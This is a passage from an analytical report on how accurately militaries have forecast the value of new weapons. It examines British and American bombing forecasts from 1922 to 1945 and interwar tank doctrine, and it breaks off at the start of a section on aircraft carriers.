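# How accurately militaries have forecast the value of unproven technologies

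## What a forecast of a weapon's value has to get right

Military technology forecasting is the attempt to judge what a new weapon, vehicle or information system will be worth before a war has tested it. Armed forces have little choice but to make these forecasts, because a warship or combat aircraft takes years to develop and then serves for decades, so ordering one means relying on a prediction of how a future war will go. *Forecasts of Future War* (Albright, 1972), a study of predictions made between the world wars, lists the decisions that depend on such predictions: the design of the armed forces, the direction of military research, the ordering of weapons and the budget. Governments now have to make the same judgement about artificial intelligence (AI), and the record of earlier forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust their judgement.

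These forecasts have a poor reputation. Albright, a US Air Force officer, quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie, who held that events had generally proved both sides' pre-war calculations seriously wrong, including the winner's. A verdict that broad is hard to use because it doesn't separate what a forecast got right from what it got wrong. Someone who predicted in 1920 that aircraft would one day carry bombs across oceans, and that wars would therefore last a week, was right about the aircraft and wrong about the length of wars.

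### Four questions inside one forecast

To predict a weapon's value, forecasters have to judge whether the technology will work, when it will be ready, how well it will perform, and how much it will matter against an opponent who responds. They often make these four judgments without separating them. A feasibility forecast covers only whether engineers can build the technology, and by when. Military value is how much a technology changes the outcome of fighting or deterrence, after allowing for the opponent's response and the cost.

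A hypothetical army fears an attack by a neighbour with 900 tanks, which would first gather in assembly areas behind the border. Its engineers propose a missile that flies 100 kilometres and homes on the heat of a parked tank. They predict that it will work, that it will enter service in eight years and that nine shots in ten will hit. All three predictions come true. The army's planners also predict that 1,000 missiles will score 900 hits and destroy the attacking force before it moves, so the army can disband half its own tank units. The army buys the missiles at $200,000 each, or $200 million in all.

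The neighbour buys 8,100 heated inflatable tanks at $5,000 each and parks them among its real tanks, where the missile cannot tell them apart. When war comes, 1,000 missiles still score 900 hits, as the engineers promised, but because only one target in ten is real, they destroy only about 90 tanks. The other 810 attack an army that has given up half its armour. The neighbour has spent about $40 million to undo most of what $200 million bought. The dummies are a countermeasure, which is anything an opponent does to reduce a weapon's effect. The planners' forecast was an overestimate because it put the weapon's value higher than it turned out to be, whereas an underestimate puts it too low.

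The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile send warheads to several widely separated targets. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, treats it as a case of "the fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will bring a lasting advantage. In the early 1970s American policymakers backed MIRV as the answer to Soviet parity in missile numbers and to Soviet missile defences. They assumed that nobody would match American miniaturisation for a generation. The technology worked, but the Soviet Union then developed its own version and, because its missiles lifted heavier loads, could fit more warheads on each. Each country could eventually destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis.

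High costs can also make a weapon not worth keeping, even if the enemy does little to counter it. In 1966 Stanley Resor, the Secretary of the Army, said of Nike-X, a planned defence against ballistic missiles, that "all major engineering problems have been solved". Safeguard, a later system developed from Nike-X, opened a single site in 1975. The United States closed it within months because it cost too much and officials doubted that it would stop a large attack. It would have closed even if Resor had been entirely right about the engineering.

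Other weapons fail earlier, because they never perform well enough for their value to be tested. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun, which uses electromagnetic force to launch projectiles. The gun did fire at hypersonic speed, more than five times the speed of sound. But the barrels wore out quickly, the rate of fire stayed low and ships could not supply enough power. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2021, so nobody found out what a rail gun without these faults would have been worth.

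### Where the forecasts are

Written estimates, such as staff papers, testimony to legislatures and advisory board reports, are the easiest to find, but many of them are also requests for money. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists "strategic misrepresentation" by programme managers seeking funds as one cause of overly optimistic projections. It also collects official descriptions of new weapons as "game-changing" or "transformational", which are too vague for anyone to check later.

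When planners assign a number of aircraft to a number of factories and allow a number of months to destroy them, they are putting figures on accuracy, losses and effect, whether or not they think of themselves as forecasting. Intelligence estimates predict what a rival will have and when. A mistake in these estimates also leads a military to misjudge the value of its own weapons, as the mistaken American belief about Soviet miniaturisation did.

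A budget, purchase or cancellation implies a forecast, because it reveals a belief about a technology's value. Implied forecasts are useful because somebody put money behind them, but they are easy to misread. A buyer may spend little because it doubts the technology, or as a hedge, which is a limited investment that keeps an option open until the buyer knows more. Heavy spending may reflect conviction, or one service's wish to keep a mission away from another.

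### What a readiness level measures

For the question of whether a technology works, engineers have a standard measure, the technology readiness level (TRL). A researcher at NASA, the US space agency, devised the first such scale in 1974, with seven levels, and formal definitions followed in 1989, according to GAO's *TRA Guide*, a 2020 manual from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The scale now has nine levels. This is how they run for hardware in the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), in shortened form:

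| TRL | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Someone has formulated an application, perhaps without proof |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work support the critical functions, part by part |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components work together in a realistic simulated environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in such an environment |
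| 7 | A prototype close to the planned system works in operational conditions, for example in an aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests under expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system has worked under mission conditions |

By law, a major American weapons programme cannot enter full development until officials certify that its technology has worked in a "relevant environment", which corresponds to levels 5 and 6 of the scale.

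A technology can reach level 9 without being used in war, because the Department of Defense accepts operational test and evaluation, meaning trials under mission conditions, as sufficient evidence. The invented missile would have reached level 9 in its eighth year, and the neighbour's dummies would not have lowered that rating. The department warns that TRLs are "not a measure of design validity". Its testers must apply stressing conditions that represent the full range of intended uses, so they can include the countermeasures they know about, but not those the opponent has yet to think of.

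A readiness level is also a poor guide to schedule. GAO states that this kind of assessment does not measure whether a programme can meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. In many programmes, its auditors traced delays and rising costs to overoptimistic assumptions about maturing a technology. The Pentagon had no comparable scale for whether people can use the equipment until August 2025, when it announced one in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). Other scales cover manufacturing, integration and sustainment, but none of the scales takes an opponent into account.

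### Why the outcomes are hard to score

Testing a weapon's value takes a war, and wars between well-armed states are rare. A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine argues that only combat can show what counts as successful innovation, and that in peacetime armed forces can only guess. When war does come, it may not be the kind the weapon was designed for. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* describes new American equipment and methods that did well in combat, but in conflicts quite unlike the one their designers had in mind. When *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* appeared, only Russia had used hypersonic missiles in battle. Ukraine shot many of them down, and the rest did little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. This is evidence against the larger claims for such weapons, though it comes from only one user facing one set of defences.

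The value of weapons built for deterrence is even harder to judge, because they succeed by never being fired. If a missile sits unused in a silo for forty years, it is equally plausible that it prevented a war and that nobody was planning to start one.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Albright reports that Ashmore, a British general of the interwar years, apparently expected the danger from the air to make national leaders extremely cautious about starting a war. If leaders believe a prediction of ruin and hold back, the ruin never comes and the prediction looks wrong. If a service expects little from a technology, gives it little money and then sees it achieve little, the forecast looks right. Anyone who scores these forecasts by outcome alone may therefore misjudge both.

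Whether a forecast looks accurate also depends on when it is judged. The satellite navigation system GPS was a doubtful project in the 1970s, and in 1977 congressional auditors criticised it because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. At the start of the Gulf War in 1991, a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was awkward to use. Someone who predicted in 1975 that GPS would be valuable would have looked wrong for at least fifteen years. Nearly every American military vehicle, ship and aircraft now carries GPS, and the military worries about depending on it too much.

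The futurist Roy Amara generalized this pattern, saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His rule is only half right about GPS, because officials doubted its value in the short run. The rule is also hard to refute, since neither run has a defined length. Many actual forecasts also lack a definite time frame, so nobody can score them. Albright found that the British tank theorists J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart set no time frame for the developments they foresaw, and that the Italian airpower theorist Giulio Douhet wrote of Japan and the United States bombing each other "in the not too distant future".

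### Which cases scholars chose

Since the 1980s, academics have studied a related subject, military innovation, meaning a major change in how an armed force fights, which may raise or lower its effectiveness. Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017) calls Barry Posen the father of the field. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen argued that doctrine, an armed force's agreed way of fighting with the equipment and units it has, changes when powerful outsiders work with maverick officers. In Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991), change comes when one faction within a service wins an argument over "a new theory of victory". In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed the field and sorted it into four schools, which explain change by civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within them, and culture.

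Grissom also wrote that, in practice, "only reforms that produce greater military effectiveness are studied as innovations", and that few scholars would consider studying counterproductive ones. After what he described as an extensive search, Rosen reported "no clear-cut cases of bad innovation" in the US military, whose mistakes all seemed to him to be failures to innovate. Posen cautioned, in a line Tuck (2023) quotes, that neither innovation nor stability "should be valued a priori". Tuck thinks military historians in general have ignored this caution, explaining defeats by the loser's attachment to an outdated way of war and victories by the winner's grasp of the new one.

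For anyone who wants to know how accurate military forecasts are, this is a serious problem, and some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that armed forces assess 40 new technologies, with these results:

| | Turned out to matter | Turned out not to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: it will matter | 10 | 10 |
| Forecast: it will not | 4 | 16 |

The forecasters were right 26 times in 40, or 65 percent, and they overestimated more than twice as often as they underestimated. A historian who studied only the technologies that raised effectiveness would see just the left-hand column, with 10 correct forecasts and 4 underestimates. Accuracy would rise to 71 percent. Because this selection excludes every overestimate, all the remaining errors would be overly cautious, and the historian could only conclude that armed forces are too conservative.

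Rosen's search deserves more weight than that, since he did not simply leave out bad innovations. But only a war can show clearly that an innovation was bad, and most peacetime changes are never tested in the war they were meant for. Kendrick Kuo's later dissertation, *Military Magic*, does find harmful innovations, and some of its cases come from the American services.

Critics of military spending can make the reverse mistake. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* draws most of its examples from weapons that somebody had claimed would be revolutionary, such as the rail gun and the airborne laser. This is like reading only the top row of the table, where accuracy is 50 percent and every error is an overestimate. The same 40 forecasts can therefore make forecasters look too conservative or too gullible, depending on who picks the cases. Memory also skews the choice of cases because,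 as the article acknowledges, people rarely talk about an innovation once it has proved not worth the trouble.

A fair count would need examples from all four cells, but no complete list of military forecasts exists from which to draw a random sample. This report instead uses seven deliberately chosen cases: the bomber, tanks and aircraft carriers, the atomic bomb, the long-range ballistic missile, the 1990s predictions of war in 2020, drones, and military AI. Each has at least one dated forecast and an outcome to compare it with, and the forecasts include both good and bad ones. A success rate across the seven would still mean little because all of these technologies became famous. That leaves the fewest examples in the bottom right-hand cell, which covers bad ideas that officers rejected and that came to nothing.

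## The bomber: British and American forecasts, 1922 to 1945

The bomber is an unusually clear case because its forecasters wrote down their arithmetic. From 1922, British officials estimated how heavily an enemy could bomb Britain and how many civilians would die. In 1941, American officers estimated how many aircraft they would need to wreck German industry. Both groups multiplied a few assumed figures, most of which can be compared with actual figures from the war.

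### Fifty casualties per ton

During the First World War, German raiders dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles, killing 1,413 people and injuring some 3,400, or about 16 casualties per ton. Each ton did more harm in London because it was more crowded. The Air Staff, the planners at the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), calculated 121 casualties per ton for two daylight raids on London in 1917–18 and 52 for sixteen night raids. In 1924 they settled on 50 casualties per ton for densely populated areas, a third of them deaths. *The Expected Attack* and *The Expected Consequences*, two chapters of *Problems of Social Policy* (1950) by Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, trace how officials used this number.

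The night-raid ratio came from 1,088 casualties and an estimated 21 tons of bombs. Titmuss notes that the official history of the air war gives about 24.5 tons for the same raids. The casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush to a shelter. Without those people, and with the larger tonnage, the ratio falls to about 38 casualties per ton. The sample was also so small that a single disaster at a printing works, with 123 casualties, added about six to the ratio. A fixed ratio made little sense for a long attack, because people would flee the city and later bombs would fall among fewer of them.

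By 1937 most senior civil servants no longer knew where the 50 had come from. They went on applying it each time the Air Staff raised its estimate of the bombs to come:

| Year | Expected weight of attack |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day on London, indefinitely |
| 1924 | 100 tons on London in the first 24 hours, 75 in the next, then 50 a day |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day in the first weeks |
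| 1937 | 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 in the first 24 hours |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

The Air Staff reached its figure of 644 tons a day by first estimating that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons a day. It took off a third for aircraft that would attack France instead, then made further deductions for British fighters, guns, bad weather and forced landings. The deductions were sensible enough, but the exact figure hid how much guesswork had gone into it.

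Also in 1937, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, wanted to know the cost of compensating bombing victims. It assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At 50 casualties per ton, that implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's figure.

News from the Spanish Civil War then pushed the ratio higher. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, and at the end of that year the Home Office adopted a ratio of 72 casualties per ton. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, where 730 tons had caused an average of 17.2 casualties per ton. This lower ratio turned out to be almost exactly right, but Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the planners saw it.

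### What the bombs did

German attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000, according to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter by Titmuss. In the night raids of 1940–41, a ton of high explosive on a large city caused between 15 and 20 casualties, of whom four or five died. Setting the 1937 assumption beside the outcome shows where the error lay:

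| | 1937 assumption | Whole war |
|---|---|---|
| Length of attack | 60 days | About five and a half years |
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 71,000 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Killed per ton | 17 | 0.8 |

The committee expected ten times as many deaths as occurred, even though the Germans eventually dropped twice the tonnage it had assumed. Its estimate of deaths per ton was therefore about twenty times too high. The comparison is rough, because the dead include victims of flying bombs and rockets.

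The Air Staff expected German aircraft to drop nearly 10,000 tons of bombs on London in the first fortnight, more than they dropped on the city in the entire war. The slower attack gave people time to leave or build shelters, which made the casualty forecast even less accurate.

Part of the twentyfold error in deaths per ton came from overestimating nearly fourfold how many people a ton would kill in a large city. The committee expected 17 deaths, and the actual number was four or five. The remaining fivefold error arose mostly because the committee treated every ton as if it would land in the middle of a city, while many bombs fell in less crowded places. Even within London, a ton caused about 20 casualties where more than forty people lived on each acre, and about three where fewer than five did. The Air Staff already had a national average of 16 casualties per ton from the First World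 War. If the committee had used it, the forecast would have been two-thirds lower.

Titmuss thought the gap was too wide for technical factors alone to explain. He attributed part of it to shelters and other precautions, and the rest to exaggerated ideas of German strength, uncritical use of old data and a lack of research. Before the war, the government had been unwilling to pay for research into high-explosive bombs. Such research might also have prevented the opposite mistake of underestimating damage to houses.

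A pre-war committee had expected at least 500,000 houses to be destroyed or beyond repair in the first year, and one to two million more to be substantially damaged. By May 1944 bombs had destroyed about 175,000 and damaged some three million, though that count includes some houses more than once. The Germans had dropped far fewer bombs than the planners expected, so Titmuss concluded that each ton had damaged more housing than the planners had allowed for. On average, a ton of bombs on a built-up area wrecked ten houses, made 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged another 80. The bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian they killed. By June 1941 some 2,250,000 people had lost their homes, at least temporarily, and the scale of the problem surprised the authorities.

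In June 1940 the scientists J.D. Bernal and F. Garwood predicted the effects of a raid on Coventry by 500 bombers, and a government publication later stated that the real raid had exactly confirmed their forecast. But only 330 bombers came, and they dropped half as many bombs as the two men had assumed. If the damage did match the forecast, each bomb did twice the damage they had predicted. Their forecast also did not mention people made homeless.

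### Beds, burial forms and troops

British departments treated the casualty figures as facts in their planning. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1,000,000 and 2,800,000 hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month, and in April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. Officials also gave up on insuring property. First World War bombing had done £14,250 of damage per ton over the whole war and £35,000 per ton in the most expensive twelve months. A committee used the higher figure and concluded that bombs might do £550 million of damage in three weeks.

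Forecasts of panic had even less evidence behind them. Titmuss searched thousands of government papers and found hardly a hint that the fear of collapsing morale rested on more than instinct. In 1931 the first committee on evacuation saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight" from London. The police commissioner later asked for some 17,000 troops to control the crowds. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, or three to four million cases in six months on the government's figures. A professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the ministry in May 1939 that he had seen no marked increase in acute mental illness there, and British civilians did not collapse under the bombing either.

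Some of the planning saved lives, even though the numbers behind it were bad. In the outer boroughs of inner London, the share of residents killed or injured was about a third of that in the centre, so moving people even a short distance helped. By prompting evacuation, the forecast prevented some of the deaths it predicted, but this can explain only part of its tenfold error. The forecast may also have influenced diplomacy. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London "if we quarrelled with the German dictator".

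### How few crews found their targets

Britain's own bombers were meanwhile performing much worse than their crews believed. Heavy losses had driven the RAF to bomb at night, and crews came back with encouraging reports. In the summer of 1941 David Bensusan Butt, on the orders of an aide to Churchill, compared those reports with photographs from raids in June and July. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, he found that only one in three aircraft whose crews said they had attacked the target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, it was one in ten. Butt counted any aircraft that came within an area of about 79 square miles around the target, and he left out the many that never attacked.

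The RAF worked on navigation, but it also changed its targets. Crews who couldn't find a factory could usually find a city, so the campaign's aim shifted from damaging factories to breaking the morale of the people who worked in them. British planners were now counting on German civilians to give way under bombing, although Londoners had not done so a year earlier. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a large official inquiry based on German plants, records and thousands of interviews, found that morale did fall, but that people kept working as long as they had the means. City raids before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect German war production. Allied bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany during the war, about half the number that British planners had expected Britain to lose in sixty days.

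### The American plan of August 1941

In the same month as Butt's report, four US Army Air Forces officers led the writing of AWPD-1, a plan for defeating Germany from the air. All four had taught at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama. According to McMullen (2001), in *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey and Air Force Doctrine*, the school believed that an industrial economy depends on a few critical points, and that a country that loses enough of them will eventually have to give in. It also believed that bombers could hit those points accurately, and could fight their way to them in large formations without unacceptable losses.

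The text of the plan survives as *Victory Plan (Part B)*. The planners chose 154 targets: 50 power stations, 47 points on the railways and waterways, 27 synthetic oil plants, and 30 factories making aircraft, aluminium or magnesium. They proposed to destroy them all in six months, after which an invasion might not be necessary. They worked out the force in four steps:

1. In practice bombing from 20,000 feet, a single bomb had a 1.2 percent chance of hitting a target 100 feet square. About 220 bombers, each counted as one bomb, would give a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. A bomber group sent 36 aircraft on a mission, so that meant six group missions.
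2. In combat, aiming errors would be 2.25 times as large. Bombs would scatter more both along the line of flight and across it, so the planners squared 2.25 and multiplied the six missions by five, making 30 for each target.
3. The 154 targets would therefore take 4,620 group missions.
4. A group could fly eight missions a month, or 48 in the six months of good summer weather. Dividing 4,620 by 48, and rounding up for each type of target, gave 98 groups, or about 6,800 bombers.

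The planners assumed that combat would multiply aiming errors by 2.25. They took this figure from fifteen British attacks on one target, and admitted they had data for no other case. Because they squared the figure to calculate how many bombers they needed, using four instead would have called for three times as many.

The planners also cited a single squadron as evidence that bombers could defend themselves, noting that this British squadron of Stirling bombers had lost two aircraft and shot down 22 German fighters. They concluded that large numbers of fast, high-flying and well-armed bombers could penetrate deep into Germany by day. They were less sure of this than their critics later implied, and wrote that it would be unwise to neglect an escort fighter. But they asked only for thirteen experimental aircraft, as a hedge, with as many guns and as much armour as possible.

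In 1942 the air planners revised their estimates in *A.W.P.D.-42 Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, now with a little American combat experience. They based their accuracy estimate on the first few missions of one bomber group. The average miss on those missions ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet, and the planners chose 1,000 feet as their estimate, about 1.5 times the error in target practice. They thought accuracy should improve because the group was poorly trained. Early combat had made them more optimistic about the gap between practice and war, even though these raids had been on occupied Europe and not on Germany itself.

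### The plan against the record

The 1942 planners expected half their bombs to land within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, and the errors assumed in 1941 imply about the same share. The Strategic Bombing Survey put the actual share at about 20 percent. *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Correll 2008) gives 16 percent for 1943 and 31.8 percent over the whole war for the Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in Britain. By either overall figure, the planners were far too optimistic. Cloud and smoke hid many targets, and German fighters forced bombers into tight formations, whose bombs fell in a broad pattern around a small target.

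Heavy losses in 1943 discredited the belief that bombers could do without escorts. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, deep in Germany and beyond the range of their escorts. They lost 62 aircraft, and another 138 came back damaged. The Americans suspended such raids until the P-51 Mustang, a long-range fighter, became available that December. The planners had underestimated what a fighter could do. Phillip Meilinger, a retired Air Force pilot, explains in the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1* (2011) that most airmen thought a fighter could not have both the range of a bomber and the agility to fight interceptors. A cheap fuel tank that the pilot dropped when it was empty solved the problem.

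German repairs also upset the plan. The planners had counted on smashing each target once, then preventing repairs with occasional smaller attacks. Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid. Holding it to an average of 9 percent of capacity took 22 attacks and 6,552 bomber flights, about six times the 1,080 flights that AWPD-1 had allowed for a target. Leuna was an extreme case, with the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Europe, but the Survey found that no essential industry stayed out of action after a single attack. Aircraft factories had so much spare capacity that the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, when raids on those factories were heaviest, up from 15,596 in 1942.

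The planners forecast the timing well, erring by only a few months even though the United States had not yet entered the war. They expected a small force to start operations in April 1942 and the full offensive to run from April to September 1944. American heavy bombers flew their first raid in August 1942, and the full offensive began in the spring of 1944. The German economy held up until November 1944 and then collapsed.

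The aircraft totals are harder to judge. The plan called for more than 63,000 aircraft when the Army had ordered only about 300 heavy bombers for the year. By the end of the war the Army had bought more than 231,000 aircraft, nearly 35,000 of them strategic bombers. Meilinger counts the plan's figure as an underestimate, partly because the planners hadn't allowed for a major war with Japan. However, the gap is smaller than it looks, because the 231,000 includes every replacement the Army bought, while the 63,000 was the size of a force whose monthly replacements the planners listed separately. The tonnage is clearer evidence of an underestimate. The plan's bomb loads come to between 170,000 and 200,000 tons for all 154 targets. In the second half of 1944 alone, the British and Americans dropped 481,400 tons on Germany, although much of that fell on cities.

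The planners also made one good forecast, about electric power. They assigned nearly a third of their bombers to attacking power stations, estimating that the loss of about 50 would remove 40 percent of Germany's generating capacity. After the war the Survey calculated that losing the 45 largest stations would have removed almost 40 percent and seriously affected war production. The Allies had never made the power system a target, partly because they believed that Germany could switch electricity from one region to another. The Survey found that it could not. Its findings support the planners' judgement of how vulnerable the system was, but not their assumption that bombers could hit the stations.

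### The case for the bomber offensive

The strongest evidence in favour of the bombing concerns oil and transport. Monthly output from Germany's synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons before the attacks began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. German pilots went into combat with less training because fuel was short. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks to stop the Russians at the Vistula, but the tanks ran out of fuel and the Russians overran them. The Survey judged the attack on transport to be the decisive blow to the economy as a whole, and Allied air power to be "decisive in the war in Western Europe". The air force had an interest in that verdict, but McMullen examined how the Survey worked and decided that its findings rested on fact.

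Defenders of the campaign also point to the forces Germany had to keep at home. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, German air defences in western Europe employed 13,500 heavy guns, 32,000 light ones and 1,365,000 people by early 1944. The essay argues that those guns and men could have been disastrous for the Red Army. The official American history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that the share of German day fighters on the western front rose from 30 percent in July 1943 to 56 percent in October. From early 1944 American escorts sought out those fighters and shot them down faster than Germany could train pilots. On the day of the Normandy landings, the German air force had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose them.

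All of this makes the bomber a valuable weapon, but it bears out only part of the original forecasts. AWPD-1 was right to choose oil and transport as targets. It did not predict that the bombers would achieve so much by drawing enemy fighters into battle with their escorts, or by tying down guns that might have gone to the Russian front. Those benefits also have to be weighed against the resources used and the lives lost. Britain put 40 to 50 percent of its war production into its air forces and the United States 35 percent, and nearly 160,000 of their airmen died or went missing, though these figures cover every kind of air operation. Germany put 40 percent of its production into its air force.

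The Allied armies also contributed to the economic collapse. Soviet troops captured the Romanian oilfields in August 1944, and the loss of territory accounted for nearly a third of the fall in German steel output between July and December. The Survey judged that German forces would have had to stop fighting within a few months even without an invasion of Germany itself. Allied armies overran them before the full effects of the collapse reached the front, so the planners' largest hope, that bombing would make an invasion unnecessary, was never tested.

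## Tanks and aircraft carriers between the world wars

British and American airmen judged the bomber's value similarly, so it is hard to tell whether a different judgement would have served them better. Tanks and aircraft carriers allow a closer comparison, because between 1919 and 1939 several militaries had access to the same machines, disagreed about their value, and then fought one another with the forces they had built.

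### How many tanks belong in a tank division

Britain introduced the tank in 1916, and for a decade after the First World War it did more than any other country to work out how to use tanks. In 1927 the army assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force on Salisbury Plain, where tanks and armoured cars trained alongside motorised artillery, engineers and machine-gunners. The army disbanded the force the following year. Many tank officers thought the slower vehicles only held the tanks back, and the brigade that Percy Hobart commanded from 1934 consisted entirely of tanks. Hobart expected fast tanks linked by radio to win battles largely on their own.

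The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks, so German officers read British manuals, used canvas dummies on exercises and trained a few crews at a secret school in the Soviet Union. Most of them came to see the tank as one part of combined arms, in which each kind of unit covers the weaknesses of the others. For example, a hidden gun crew can knock out a tank before anyone inside has seen the gun, but artillery can pin that crew down and infantry can capture the gun, allowing the tanks to move again.

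The difference is visible in how each army built a standard armoured division, if the German motorcycle troops count as infantry:

| Division | Tank battalions | Infantry battalions |
|---|---|---|
| German, 1935 | 4 | 3 |
| British, 1939 | 6 | 2 |
| German, 1941 | 2 or 3 | 5 |
| British, 1942 | 3 | 4 |

The Germans also got the mixture of tanks and infantry wrong at first, though by less than the British. Their first armoured divisions had more tank battalions than infantry battalions. They changed the proportions only after fighting in Poland and France, partly to spread a limited stock of tanks over twice as many divisions.

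### The desert, 1941–42

In North Africa the British first fought the Italians and won easily. In two months from December 1940, a force of about two divisions took some 130,000 prisoners. Slow, thickly armoured Matilda tanks attacked the Italian camps alongside infantry, with artillery support, while the faster tanks of the 7th Armoured Division drove ahead to cut off the retreat.

German troops under Erwin Rommel began landing in North Africa in February 1941. In June the British commander, Archibald Wavell, attacked them in Operation Battleaxe despite grave doubts about his equipment. According to the New Zealand official history, he considered the fast "cruiser" tanks unreliable, the infantry tanks too slow and the German anti-tank guns unexpectedly powerful. Winston Churchill expected a great deal from the attack, but it fell short of even the limited success Wavell had hoped for. In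 three days the British lost 91 tanks and the Germans about a dozen.

German tanks often pulled back to draw the British onto a line of hidden anti-tank guns, the deadliest of which was an 88-millimetre gun designed to shoot down aircraft. British infantry or artillery could have dealt with the gunners, but they were seldom close enough. Most British tanks could not do it themselves because the army had equipped them to fight other tanks. Their main gun fired only solid shot, which had to hit a gun or a man directly, while an explosive shell only had to land nearby.

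In November 1941 the British attacked again, in Operation Crusader, with nearly twice as many tanks as the Germans and Italians together. On the second day their three armoured brigades headed for different objectives, and the Germans wore them down largely one at a time. The British still won the campaign. New Zealand infantry, supported by slow infantry tanks, broke through to the besieged port of Tobruk, and Rommel ran short of supplies and withdrew. At Gazala in May and June 1942 the British again had more tanks, about 850 to 560, including some new American Grants, whose larger gun fired explosive shells. But they lost the battle, and Rommel then captured Tobruk and about 33,000 men.

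German doctrine does not fully explain these defeats. *Desert Armour Volume 2* (Osprey Publishing) describes the doctrine as fairly well established but says it "did not map well to the theatre", which had few railways or paved roads. Rommel also had unusually good intelligence. For the first half of 1942, he could read decoded messages in which the American military attaché in Cairo described British plans.

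### Kuo's theory and its rivals

In *Military Magic*, Kuo uses British armour as a case of an innovation that made an army worse. He argues that when a state takes on more commitments while its armed forces have less to spend, senior officers who cannot meet those commitments by ordinary means have a reason to gamble on something radical. After 1918 the British Empire was larger than ever, yet the government cut the army's budget and in 1919 told the services to assume that they would fight no great war for ten years. A few thousand men in tanks seemed to offer the striking power of a far larger force.

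Because money is tight, the officers fund the new capability by cutting older ones before anyone has shown that it can replace them. When war comes, the new capability cannot carry out the service's missions alone and is vulnerable without the older ones, and combat units have to relearn methods that their predecessors knew.

Kuo's account reverses an older explanation, in which conservative generals gave the tank pioneers too little support. Tuck, who accepts Kuo's account, describes British doctrine between the wars as radical and largely unsuited to the war the army had to fight.

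If the army had put too little faith in tanks, it should have recovered by giving its tank brigades more independence. Instead, in 1942 it replaced one of the two tank brigades in each armoured division with a brigade of infantry. That October, at El Alamein, it attacked behind the fire of nearly 900 guns. This is the best evidence for Kuo's final step, because the army improved by restoring the infantry and artillery support that its armoured divisions had given up.

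Many British officers blamed their defeats on their equipment. Claude Auchinleck, who replaced Wavell, wrote that his tanks and anti-tank guns were no match for the German ones. They were partly right, but equipment can't have been the main cause, since the Grant tanks arrived in time for Gazala and the British lost there more heavily than before.

Neglect is a competing explanation that is harder to dismiss. Aspects of History's *The Decline of the British Army Between the Wars* lists the lack of any clear strategic plan for the army first among five causes of its weakness in 1939, and calls the whole episode a failure of imagination. This explanation is partly the same as Kuo's first step, but some of the decline had nothing to do with tanks. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a recent history, *Victory to Defeat*, cooperation between the army and the air force did not return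 to its 1918 standard until 1942–43. The air force's attachment to strategic bombing is a likelier reason for that than anything Hobart did.

The weakest part of Kuo's theory is the claim that the service cut older capabilities to pay for the new one. The British army remained mostly infantry and artillery, and it bought infantry tanks specifically to work with them. Its leaders gave Hobart a brigade but never made it the focus of the army's budget. The theory explains the makeup of the armoured division, where tanks crowded out other arms, better than it explains the state of the rest of the army. Hobart's own record also complicates Kuo's account. StrategyPage counts the 7th Armoured Division among the interwar decisions that paid off in the war, and Hobart was the first to train that division, in Egypt in 1938 and 1939.

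### Carriers that existed only on paper

Billy Mitchell, an Army airman, made the most famous American forecast about aircraft and ships. In July 1921 his bombers sank the *Ostfriesland*, a captured German battleship, and he argued that land-based bombers had made surface fleets obsolete. The ship was at anchor with nobody aboard to fire back or repair the damage, so the Navy could learn little from the trial about a battle at sea.

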